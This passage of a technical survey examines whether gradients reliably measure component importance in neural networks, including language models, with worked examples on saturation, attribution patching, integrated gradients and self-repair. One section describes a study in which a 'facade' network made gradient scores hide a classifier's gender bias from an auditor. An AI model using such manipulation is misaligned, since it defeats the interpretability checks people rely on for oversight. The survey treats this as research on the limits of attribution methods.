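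On a single input with two possible answers, this doesn't change how components rank, because every gradient shrinks by the same factor. Averaging over inputs can distort the ranking, though. Suppose component A affects the logit difference on 90% of inputs, where the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, and component B affects it equally steeply on the other 10%, where the probability is 0.6. The average gradient magnitude is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for A and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for B. B scores about 44 times as high because the model is unsure on the inputs where B is active. Mozer and Smolensky changed their error function to avoid much the same problem with squared error.

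Multiplying the gradient by the activation can still understate a component's importance. Suppose one component supplies the correct answer's entire lead of 10 logits over its only rival. The loss is about 0.00005, and removing the component raises it to 0.69. The gradient times the activation predicts a rise of only 0.0005.

#### Optimal Brain Damage

A year after *Skeletonization*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, dealt with vanishing gradients by discarding the gradient altogether. They wanted to delete individual weights from a trained network, and expanded the change in the error E caused by changing each weight u_i by δu_i:

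δE = Σ g_i δu_i + ½ Σ h_ii δu_i² + …

Here g_i is the gradient, h_ii is the second derivative with respect to the same weight, and the dots stand for higher-order terms and terms that involve pairs of weights. If training has reached a minimum of the error, the gradient averaged over the training set is zero for every weight, so ranking weights by the first-order term gives them all the same score, zero. Le Cun and colleagues therefore dropped the first-order term. They also dropped the terms represented by the dots. Since deleting a weight with value u_i means δu_i = −u_i, they scored each weight by its "saliency", ½h_ii u_i².

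For the trained one-weight network of the previous section, where w = 1 and the gradient is zero, the second derivative of the squared error is 2. The saliency is therefore ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which is exactly how much the error rises when the weight is deleted. Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the saliency, because the second derivative h falls by a factor of c² when the squared weight u² rises by the same factor.

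Le Cun and colleagues tried it on a network with 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The predicted error matched the actual error for about the first 800 deletions, and after retraining, the network did almost as well without 1,500 of its parameters. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) kept all the second derivatives, including the terms for pairs of weights. They reported that Optimal Brain Damage, which leaves those terms out, often removes the wrong weights.

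Second derivatives also help less with cross-entropy than with the squared error that Le Cun and colleagues used. The squared error has a second derivative of 2 with respect to the output, however good the fit is. With two possible answers, the second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logit difference is p(1 − p), which approaches zero along with the gradient. For the component that supplies a lead of 10 logits, adding the second-order term raises the predicted increase in loss from removing it from 0.0005 to 0.0027, but the true increase is 0.69.

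#### Encoders that share a loss

The same factor makes one component's gradient depend on how well the others perform. *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning* (Wei, Luo and Luo, 2025) studies models with an encoder for each type of input, such as sound and video, and a fusion module that combines their outputs. In the simplest design, the two representations are concatenated and passed to a linear classifier, so each logit is the sum of an audio part and a video part.

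Suppose the audio part puts the correct answer's logit 2 above that of the only other answer. With audio alone, the correct answer has a probability of 0.88, and the factor on the audio gradient is 0.12. If the video part adds 3 to the logit difference, the probability rises to 0.993 and the factor falls to 0.007. The gradient reaching the audio encoder is then about 18 times smaller, although the encoder still contributes 2 to the logit difference. Whether the audio part has become less important depends on how importance is measured. Removing it lowers the logit difference by 2 in both cases, but raises the loss by 0.57 without the video part and by only 0.04 with it.

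Wei and colleagues argue that this suppression gets worse during training because each encoder gets better at favouring the right answer. They measured it on CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express six emotions. The gradient reaching the audio encoder was smaller than in a model trained on audio alone, the gap widened in the middle of training, and the gradient fell rapidly after the 20th pass through the data. Their proof assumes that the video representation already favours the correct class. If the video favours the wrong emotion, it makes the audio gradient larger.

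By the end of training, the audio branch could correctly classify 59.6% of clips by itself, compared with 36.7% for the video branch and 65.1% for both together, so the falling gradient did not mean that the model had stopped relying on sound. It did hurt learning, though. When Wei and colleagues gave each encoder its own loss, the audio branch reached 63.1%, the video branch 69.1%, and the full model 77.5%.

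### Which output to differentiate

Taking the gradient of a logit avoids the vanishing factor, but this gradient is arbitrary in another way. Srinivas and Fleuret add the same function g(x) to every logit of a classifier. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss don't change. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function.

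They studied gradients at the input, but the same algebra applies inside the network. If a component with activation a adds 100a to every logit, the gradient of each logit with respect to a rises by 100, but the probabilities don't change. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect by altering VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps made from the altered model's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever the class, while heatmaps made from its probabilities did not change.

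Ablations have the same problem when their effect is measured on a single logit, because that logit includes g. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring how deleting pixels changes probabilities or accuracy. Using the difference between two logits solves the problem for both gradients and interventions, because g cancels in the subtraction.

Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why logit gradients look sensible in ordinary networks when the training loss doesn't determine them. They suggest that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. To test this, they trained some networks to improve the hidden model and others to worsen it. Gradients from the improved networks identified the pixels an ordinary network could do without better than that network's own gradients did. For pixels at least, a plausible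 gradient map may reflect the structure of the data more than how the network reaches its decision.

### Changing gradients on purpose

Loss gradients can't be shifted freely, but adding a small ripple to the loss can still change them. Srinivas and Fleuret add ε·sin(mx). With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, this changes the loss by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 100.

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) similarly manipulated the gradients of working language models. They trained a small "facade" network to give every answer about the same probability but have large gradients at chosen tokens, either the first word of the text or common words such as "the". They then merged it with a normal BERT classifier by adding the two networks' outputs. The facade contributed almost nothing to the decision, so the merged model agreed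 with the original on 99% of examples in sentiment classification and 98% in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

In sentiment classification, the first word had the highest importance score in 8.3% of sentences before the merger and 99.5% after. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort biographies into surgeons and physicians, deliberately using data with a strong gender bias. A facade moved the scores of words like "he" and "her" from 15% above the average word to 56% below it, so an auditor who relied on those scores would have missed the bias.

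The score in these experiments was the gradient multiplied by the word's embedding, the vector that represents it, so it already included the missing factor from premise 4. Premise 3 failed, because the slope at the actual input was correct but was a poor guide to any larger change. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a zero embedding to the real one, barely changed, with the first word ranked highest in 2.2% of sentences before and 2.8% after. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the Integrated Gradients figure for sentiment rose to 47.8%.

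All of this is a worst case that someone has to build deliberately. It shows that a model's predictions don't determine its gradients, but not how often ordinary training produces such a mismatch. *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?* (Yasin, Hare and Marcu, 2024) reports that gradients fail to identify some important features, and the paper doesn't mention any manipulation.

### Averages and parameter counts

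A component has a separate gradient for each example, so ranking components requires combining each one's gradients into a single number. Two ways to do this are to take the norm of the average gradient or the average of the gradient norms, and they can rank components in opposite orders. Suppose component A has a gradient of +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half, while B has a gradient of 0.2 on all of them. The norm of the average is 0 for A and 0.2 for B, while the average of the norms is 1 for A and 0.2 for B.

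The first method comes free with an ordinary backward pass, because the loss on a batch is already an average. The result then depends on the size of the batch. If μ is the average gradient over all the data, σ² is the total variance of the gradient across examples, and a batch has n examples drawn independently, the expected squared norm of the batch's gradient is

‖μ‖² + σ²/n

For A this is 1/n, and for B it is 0.04, so A ranks first with batches of fewer than 25 examples and B ranks first with larger batches. Near a minimum of the training loss, μ is close to zero for every weight, so the gradient norm from a single batch mostly measures how much the gradient varies from example to example.

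A component's gradient norm also depends on how many weights the component has. If it has N weights and the entries of its gradient have typical size r, the norm is about r√N. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights and an attention head about 197,000, or 24 times fewer. With entries of the same typical size, the block's norm would be nearly five times the head's. Dividing each norm by √N removes this difference. Dividing by N overcorrects, making the head's value nearly five times the block's.

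Whether to correct for size depends on the intervention. Ablation removes the whole component, so a large component that does more should score higher. But ignoring layer size can cause problems when scoring individual weights. Tanaka and colleagues show that weight times gradient has the same total at every layer of a plain network, so its average per weight is inversely proportional to the number of weights in the layer. Methods that delete the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network therefore take most of them from the largest layer. In image classifiers pruned before training, two such methods eventually deleted an entire layer while other layers still had weights that could be removed, leaving the network unable to learn.

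### Which scores survive

The table compares three measures under each change, using the same metric for all three. "Removal" means zero ablation, except for the facade, where it means deleting the word.

| Change | Gradient magnitude | Gradient × activation | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale a ReLU neuron's weights | Changes | Same | Same |
| Add one function to every logit, metric is a single logit | Changes | Changes | Changes |
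| Add one function to every logit, metric is the loss or a logit difference | Same | Same | Same |
| Strengthen a component that supplies the right answer's whole lead, metric is the loss | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Merge with a facade network | Can change greatly | Changes greatly | Should change little |
| Use larger batches | Usually falls | Same on average, if multiplied example by example | Same on average |

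Multiplying by the activation fixes the failures caused by units and scale, which are the ones that count against premise 4. Using a logit difference corrects for both the shift in the logits and the shrinking factor in the loss. Neither method helps with the facade, where the slope at the model's actual state poorly predicts the effect of a larger change.

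## Small gradients with large effects

Premise 3, that the gate derivative approximates the effect of removing a component, holds only if the metric changes roughly linearly as the component's activation goes from its present value to the replacement. If the change is nonlinear, a component can have a gradient of zero and still account for the whole output. Multiplying the gradient by the activation can't correct this, because the product is also zero.

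### What the straight line leaves out

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write out the error for activation patching, and the same formula applies to ablation. Hold the rest of the computation fixed and treat the metric M as a function of one component's activation a. If an intervention changes a by δ, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The term g·δ is the first-order estimate, the gradient times the change. H is the matrix of second derivatives, whose entry H_ij is the rate at which the gradient for entry i changes as entry j moves. Multiplying each H_ij by the changes in both entries and adding up gives δᵀHδ, the amount the slope would change over the whole move if it kept changing at its initial rate. The second-order term is half of this, because the change in slope grows steadily from zero and so averages half its final value. The remainder Φ is the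 effect of the curvature changing along the way.

If H changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, the size of the remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Doubling δ doubles the first-order estimate, quadruples the second-order term and multiplies the bound on Φ by eight.

A zero gradient eliminates only the first-order term, g·δ, of the change in M. Suppose a component's activation has two entries, a₁ and a₂, and M = a₁a₂. At (0, 0) both entries of the gradient are zero, because changing either a₁ or a₂ alone leaves the product at zero. Changing both to 1 raises M to 1, and the whole increase comes from the second-order term. Attention scores are sums of products like this, so a component that includes both factors can behave the same way.

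H depends on everything between the component and the metric. Zhang and Wang trace most of attribution patching's error to this part of the network and estimate the second-order term with one extra backward pass.

### Flat regions

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the standard example of saturation:

M = 1 − relu(1 − a)

M equals a when a is below 1, and equals 1 otherwise. At a = 2 the gradient is 0, but zero ablation lowers M from 1 to 0. All higher derivatives at a = 2 are also 0, so the entire effect is in the remainder. Derivatives at a = 2 give no information about how M behaves below a = 1. The limit on the remainder doesn't apply, because the slope jumps at a = 1 and H doesn't exist there.

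The gradient still correctly predicts the effect of smaller changes. If a averages 1.5 over the data, mean ablation moves it from 2 to 1.5 and M stays the same, as the gradient predicts. The estimate also depends on the starting point. It is zero for lowering a from 2 to 0, but at a = 0 the gradient is 1, so the linear estimate for raising a back to 2 is an increase of 2 in M, twice the actual increase of 1.

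A year earlier, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) had measured how common flat regions are in Inception, an image classifier, in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. They took thirty random images, multiplied every pixel by a factor α, and raised α from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class flattened out for every image, and for most of them this happened by about α = 0.2. The logit flattened too, so using logits instead of probabilities would not have helped. Because they scaled all the pixels together, the experiment shows saturation in the response to a whole image, not to any one component.

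The gradients that remain in a flat region can also be largest on pixels that matter little to the prediction. Inception labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. In darkened copies of the photograph, where the probability was still rising with brightness, the largest gradients lay on the camera.

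Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features well. This would explain how a good network can have a lot of saturation even though saturation slows training. If the hypothesis also holds for components, small gradients would be common among the components that a model has learned to use reliably.

### Attention weights

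An attention head scores each token it may attend to by taking the dot product of that token's key vector and the attending token's query vector. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one token's score changes, its weight w follows an S-shaped curve with slope w(1 − w). The slope is 0.25 at w = 0.5, but only 0.0099 at w = 0.01 or w = 0.99.

Suppose w = 0.01 and patching raises the score by 6. This multiplies the odds w/(1 − w) by e⁶, or about 403, and brings the weight to 0.80. The true rise is 0.79, about 13 times the first-order estimate of 0.0099 × 6 = 0.06. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.23, which still leaves out 0.56 of the rise.

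When the attention weight goes back from 0.80 to 0.01, the slope at the start is 0.16, so the straight line predicts a drop of 0.95. That would make the weight negative, but it is only about 20% more than the actual drop of 0.79. For attention, the serious underestimates therefore occur when the gradient is taken from the run in which the weight is close to 0 or 1.

The factor w(1 − w) enters the gradient when backpropagation passes from the attention weight to the score, so it scales the gradients at the query and key but not the gradient at the attention weight. A head can therefore have a large gradient at an attention weight and almost none at the query and key that determine it.

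### How far a score has to move

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, work out how much a score must rise before a small attention weight becomes large. Let α be the starting weight, L = log(1/α), and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For any positive t,

- if the score rises by at most L − t, the weight stays at or below σ(−t − log(1 − α));
- if the score rises by at least L + t, the weight reaches at least σ(t).

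For α = 0.01, L is 4.6. With t = 1, a rise of 3.6 or less leaves the weight at 0.27 or less, and a rise of 5.6 or more brings it to at least 0.73.

The threshold L grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, while the slope falls in proportion to α. This makes the straight line much worse for very small weights:

| Starting weight | Slope | Score rise needed for a weight of 0.5 | Predicted rise in weight | Actual rise in weight |
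|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 4.6 | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.0009 | 0.50 |

Between the last two rows the gradient falls by a factor of 100, but the score has to move only twice as far.

Whether an intervention gets past the threshold depends on which part of the model's internal state it changes. Let r be the gradient of the score with respect to the internal state at a token, and Δ the difference between that state on two inputs. To first order, copying the whole state from one input to the other changes the score by r·Δ. Copying only the part along a single direction can raise it by up to ½(r·Δ + ‖r‖‖Δ‖). If r and Δ are at right angles, copying the whole state doesn't change the score to first order, but copying along the best direction raises it by ½‖r‖‖Δ‖. A method that searches for the most effective direction can therefore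 raise attention that ordinary patching would leave low.

To test how often this happens in practice, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated their interventions in six small language models while holding all later attention weights at their original values. Copying a token's whole state kept 90% of its summed effect, while directions trained to produce the other input's answer kept 61% of theirs. Rising attention weights therefore probably account for only a small part of the effect of ordinary patching of a token's state, though queries and keys can affect the output only through attention weights.

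The formula also describes only a single head in the first layer that reads the changed state. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's worked example, no head's attention in that layer rose by more than 0.02, and the rise came in a later layer. When they used the formula to predict where an effect would run through attention, it did no better than simple measures such as the size of the change in the state.

### Two failures of attribution patching

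Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching misses in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored individual neurons, and each head's query, key, value and output, separately at every token position. They worried more about underestimates than overestimates, because a researcher who patches the top-ranked components will soon discover that some of them do nothing, but will never test an important one near the bottom of the list. They found two kinds of underestimate and called their corrected version of attribution patching AtP\*.

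#### Saturated attention

In one test on the 12-billion-parameter model, the prompts asked for the country of either Barcelona or Beijing. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, and patching many of these greatly changed an attention weight.

The problem can be fixed by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear approximation only from the attention weights onwards. For a query, Kramár and colleagues combine the query from the other prompt with the original keys, compute the new weights, and multiply each weight's change by the metric's gradient with respect to that weight. Suppose the metric rises by 2 per unit of the weight that went from 0.01 to 0.80, and doesn't depend on the head's other weights. Ordinary attribution patching approximates that weight's change as 0.06, so it estimates an effect of 2 × 0.06 = 0.12. The corrected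 estimate is 2 × 0.79 = 1.58, which is exact if everything after the attention weights is linear.

Keys take more work, because one key affects the attention of every later token that can attend to it. Recomputing all the weights for each key separately would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But when one score changes, the head's other weights for that query stay in the same proportions, so a single number is enough to update them all. This makes the time proportional to the square of the length instead. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes.

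#### Cancellation

A component can affect the output directly, by adding to the vector from which the model computes its logits, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient's linear estimate is correct for the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 11%, at −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a hundredth of the true effect. The error is large relative to the total because the two effects nearly cancel, and it can occur without saturation. Later components that compensate for changes in earlier ones can create such opposing effects.

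The remedy, which Kramár and colleagues call GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. The score is the sum of the absolute values of these estimates, divided by the number of layers minus one. (The subtraction makes up for the component's own layer, where the estimate is always zero.)

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers, and the indirect effect passes through just one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 10. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (10 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.92. This is close to the true effect of 1 only because of the numbers chosen, but it ranks the component high enough for a researcher to test it. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

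Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three neurons in the Barcelona test whose ranks GradDrop improved most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 times among neurons with any direct effect. Such high ratios would be expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains its low rank, the opposing effects must both have been indirect.

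#### How well the corrections work

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how many forward passes each one needed to find and confirm the most important components. Uncorrected attribution patching beat all the alternatives, which included patching components in random groups and narrowing down the groups with large effects. AtP\* improved on it and missed only a small minority of components. Most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax.

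GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. Kramár and colleagues recommend using both corrections for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

These results concern rankings, and Kramár and colleagues don't report how close the estimates came to the true effects. They are less confident about whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and the function may curve more. On the indirect-object task, AtP\* did notably worse when they restored original activations in a run on the corrupted prompt than when they did the reverse, and they had no satisfactory explanation. A straight-line estimate depends on which end it starts from, but that alone isn't enough to predict which direction should be worse.

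Neither correction guarantees that every important component is found, so they added a check. They patch random subsets of the components below the top of the list and compare the effects of subsets that contain a given component with the effects of those that don't. From this they calculate, at a chosen level of confidence, how large the effect of any missed component could be. The check assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up.

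### Averaging the gradient along the path

A more general remedy is to measure the slope at many points between the two activations instead of at one end. In the 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues added up the gradients from the darkened copies of an image and called the result integrated gradients. For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of entry i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

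which is the average gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, multiplied by the change in the entry. As they note, economists had already used the same formula, under the name Aumann-Shapley, to divide the cost of a project among its participants.

To score a component, the method uses its activation as x and the replacement value as x′. In the saturation example, a goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying that by the change in a gives ½ × 2 = 1, which is the true effect. In practice, the average is estimated from a limited number of points. Taking the slope at the end of each of 5 equal steps gives an estimated effect of 0.8, and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues say in the 2017 paper that the method works with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

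When only one component changes, the integral equals the effect of the intervention, which a single patched forward pass gives exactly. Integrating separately for every component therefore takes more compute than patching each one. Zhang and Wang put the compute for attention heads in models with 8 billion or more parameters at about 25 GPU-days per task, using ten points per head. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, that means 10,240 backward passes per prompt, compared with 1,024 forward passes for patching every head.

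The method takes little compute when all the components move along the path together, because each backward pass then computes the gradients for all of them. Their scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the effect of changing all the components at once. But a component's share of this joint effect can differ from the effect of changing that component alone.

The shares also depend on the path. Let M = min(a, b), with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. On the straight path, b is three times a, so the minimum is always a. Component a therefore scores 1 and b scores 0, although setting either of them to zero lowers M from 1 to 0. A path that first raises a to 1 and then raises b gives the whole score to b. The Shapley-Shubik method averages over both orders and gives each component ½.

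Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path. They also prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. In the example, a and b have interchangeable roles but different values, so this proof doesn't settle how to divide the score between them. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either their own answer or the even split is "somewhat subjective".

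## Large gradients with small effects

Removing a component is usually a much larger change than the one its gradient describes, and other parts of the network may respond in ways they wouldn't to a small change. In some cases, though, the intervention doesn't change the component at all.

### Constant outputs and shared gradients

Mean ablation has no effect on a component with constant output, such as b in the first example, however large its gradient. If a component's output c adds 10c to the metric and c = 0.5 on every input, the gradient is 10, but mean ablation replaces 0.5 with 0.5.

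Whether a component's output is constant depends on which inputs are averaged. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used mean ablation to work out which attention heads GPT-2 small uses for the indirect-object task. Every prompt in the task repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would preserve any signal that a name is repeated. The paper instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, which removes the signal. If a head carried only this signal, replacing its output with the first average would not change the prediction, but replacing it with the second might change the prediction a lot. The head's gradient would be the same in both cases.

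Gradient magnitude has a further problem in transformers, where all the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same vector. At a given token, the derivative of the metric with respect to what each head adds is therefore identical. Two of the heads that copy the answer in the indirect-object task share a layer with ten other heads, and all twelve have exactly the same output gradient, including any that add nothing relevant. Only their activations tell them apart. (Gradients at the heads' weights, or before their output matrices, do differ.)

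### Compensation that starts late

Consider a component a with a backup:

M = a + relu(1 − a)

At a = 1.2 the second term is zero, so M = 1.2 and the gradient is 1. The straight-line estimate is that removing a will lower M by 1.2. Removing it actually lowers M by 0.2, because the second term becomes positive once a falls below 1 and holds M at 1. This is the reverse of the earlier saturation example, where the slope was zero at the component's present value and 1 further down.

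Compensation doesn't always make the gradient misleading. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a component P whose direct effect is to add x to a logit, and a later component N that responds by adding −0.7x. Zero-ablating P also removes N's response, so the logit drops by only 0.3x. Backpropagation includes the path through N, so the gradient times the activation is x − 0.7x = 0.3x, which matches the drop from ablation.

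N and the relu term start compensating at different points. N responds to the smallest change in P, so the gradient already includes its response. The relu term responds only after a has fallen by 0.2, so the derivative at a = 1.2 can't include that response. At a = 0.9 the relu term is active, and the gradient is correctly zero.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Three of the heads that Wang and colleagues identified, called name movers, attend to the earlier names in the prompt and copy the right one to the output. Removing all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, even though their role suggests that the model would perform far worse without them.

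Other heads had made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues selected the eight that contributed most directly to the answer after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four closely resembled the ordinary name movers even before the removal. The other four behaved differently, and two of those attended equally to both names and copied both.

Some of the compensation comes from negative heads, which normally make the answer less likely. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two of these heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the negative heads attend more to the name and the backup heads attend less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the negative heads subtract less from the answer's score and the backup heads add more to it.

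A gradient probably includes more of the negative heads' response than of the backup heads' response. The negative heads are already active, like N in the example. The backup heads contribute little in the intact model, and if their attention to the name is close to zero, the softmax is nearly flat there. A small change to the name movers would then produce almost no response from the backup heads, although fully removing the name movers produces a large one.

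*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair reflects a "standing coupling" that is present before any ablation. On the indirect-object task, the seven reachable heads that follow its proposed law are all counterweights, which suggests that gradients can reflect their compensation. Gradients would still be unreliable for heads that start contributing only after another component is removed.

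Further training can widen the gap between a head's contribution and the effect of removing it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, as a model was fine-tuned on the indirect-object task, self-repair of one name mover grew steadily until an abrupt shift. The paper hypothesizes that the number of backup heads may have increased.

### Self-repair in other models

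*The Hydra Effect* tested whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as the sport a named athlete plays. The researchers replaced each layer's output at the last token with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred answer. For most layers and prompts, this change was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

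In the examples studied closely, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP blocks, which ordinarily lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by around 0.3.

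Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads and in ordinary text. They used resample ablation on models from several families, including Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens of its training data. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the correct token's logit by 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The models partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens it was so large that removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

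#### Repair by rescaling

Some of this repair needs no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final internal vector by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's size. This step is part of LayerNorm. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, and everything else that contributes to the logits grows. Rushing and Nanda give the change in the correct token's logit ℓ, when only this last step can respond, as

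Δℓ = (S/S′ − 1)ℓ + (S/S′)ΔD

where ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose ℓ = 15, ΔD = −0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale has made up for more than half the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this figure as rough. Zero ablation changed the scale most consistently. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effects, S/S′ was above 1 for every token under zero ablation and for 91% under resample ablation. So part of the apparent repair is a side effect of the ablation, and the size of that part depends on the replacement value.

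A few neurons in later MLP blocks accounted for much of the remaining repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

#### What this implies for gradients

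Both studies compare the effect of removal with the direct effect. Neither comparison shows how wrong a gradient would be, because the direct effect leaves out the responses of later layers, while the gradient includes their responses to a small change. If self-repair restores 70% of a layer's direct effect and is proportional to the change in the layer's output, the gradient times the change will predict the effect of removal exactly.

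*The Hydra Effect* found that compensation was roughly proportional to direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line explained 92% of the variance. But each data point came from a different prompt. Showing that the response to a single layer is proportional would require changing that layer's output by different amounts on the same prompt.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) did vary the strength of a layer's contribution, in models that ordinarily show a similar kind of correction. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added. The average cosine between the two contributions is about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the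 gradient includes this kind of compensation. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Phi, however, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### Redundant components

A backup is inactive until something fails. Redundant components are both active, and either one would be enough:

M = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

The sum is 2, above the limit of 1, so both gradients are zero. Zero-ablating a alone leaves M = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and so does zero-ablating b alone. Zero-ablating both lowers M to 0. The gradient and the single ablation therefore both give each component zero importance, even though all of M comes from these two components. In a study that validates gradients against single ablations, this agreement would count as a success.

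Attention can produce the same pattern. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that when several tokens with large attention weights carry similar information, removing one token's attention score shifts most of its weight to the others. Suppose two tokens each have a value of 1 and an attention score of 5, while a third has 0 for both. The head's output is 0.997, and its gradient with respect to either of the first two tokens' scores is 0.002. Removing one of those tokens lowers the output by only 0.003, but removing both lowers it to 0.

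Activation patching can detect redundancy if it starts from the corrupted run. Suppose a and b are both 0 in that run. Restoring either one raises M from 0 to 1, and the gradient of each is 1, so every method finds both components. The reverse patch, which corrupts one component in the original run, finds neither.

### What importance means under redundancy

The ranking in each example depends on how importance is defined. In the table's backup example, b stands for relu(1 − a).

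| Component | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Drop in M, removed alone | Drop in M, removed after the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, with backup b | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| The backup b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either of the redundant pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a component is important only when removing it alone would change the prediction, the backup and both redundant components are unimportant. This definition is sensible for someone who wants to delete one component and keep the rest, but poor for explaining how the model works, since it can imply that a computation has no important parts.

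If importance means being necessary as part of a group, every component in the table is important. Wang and colleagues use this idea to check that their circuit, the set of 26 heads they consider responsible for the task, contains no unnecessary heads. A head passes if removing some set of other heads makes it matter. Every head passed, although some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

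They also required completeness, which means that the circuit and the full model should still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. A circuit that included only one of two redundant parts would fail, because removing that part would break the circuit but not the full model. Testing this fully would mean trying all of the roughly 67 million subsets of 26 heads. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed no serious gaps. However, a targeted search found subsets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, or 87% of the original value, so even a circuit based on careful interventions had missed redundant parts.

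Group necessity is also an easy standard to meet. Searching more groups can only make a component look more important, and removing many components at once may put the model in a state it never reaches on real inputs. Backup components can meet the standard even if they do nothing when the model is intact.

A third option is to judge a component's importance by what it contributes when nothing has been removed. If mains electricity lights a room while a generator stands by, the mains is the source of the light, even though the generator would keep the room lit if the mains were cut. By this standard, component a is important and its backup isn't. The redundant pair is harder to judge, because together they supply twice what is needed. Integrated gradients gives each of them ½, but this follows from its rule for dividing credit and doesn't measure which one produced the output.

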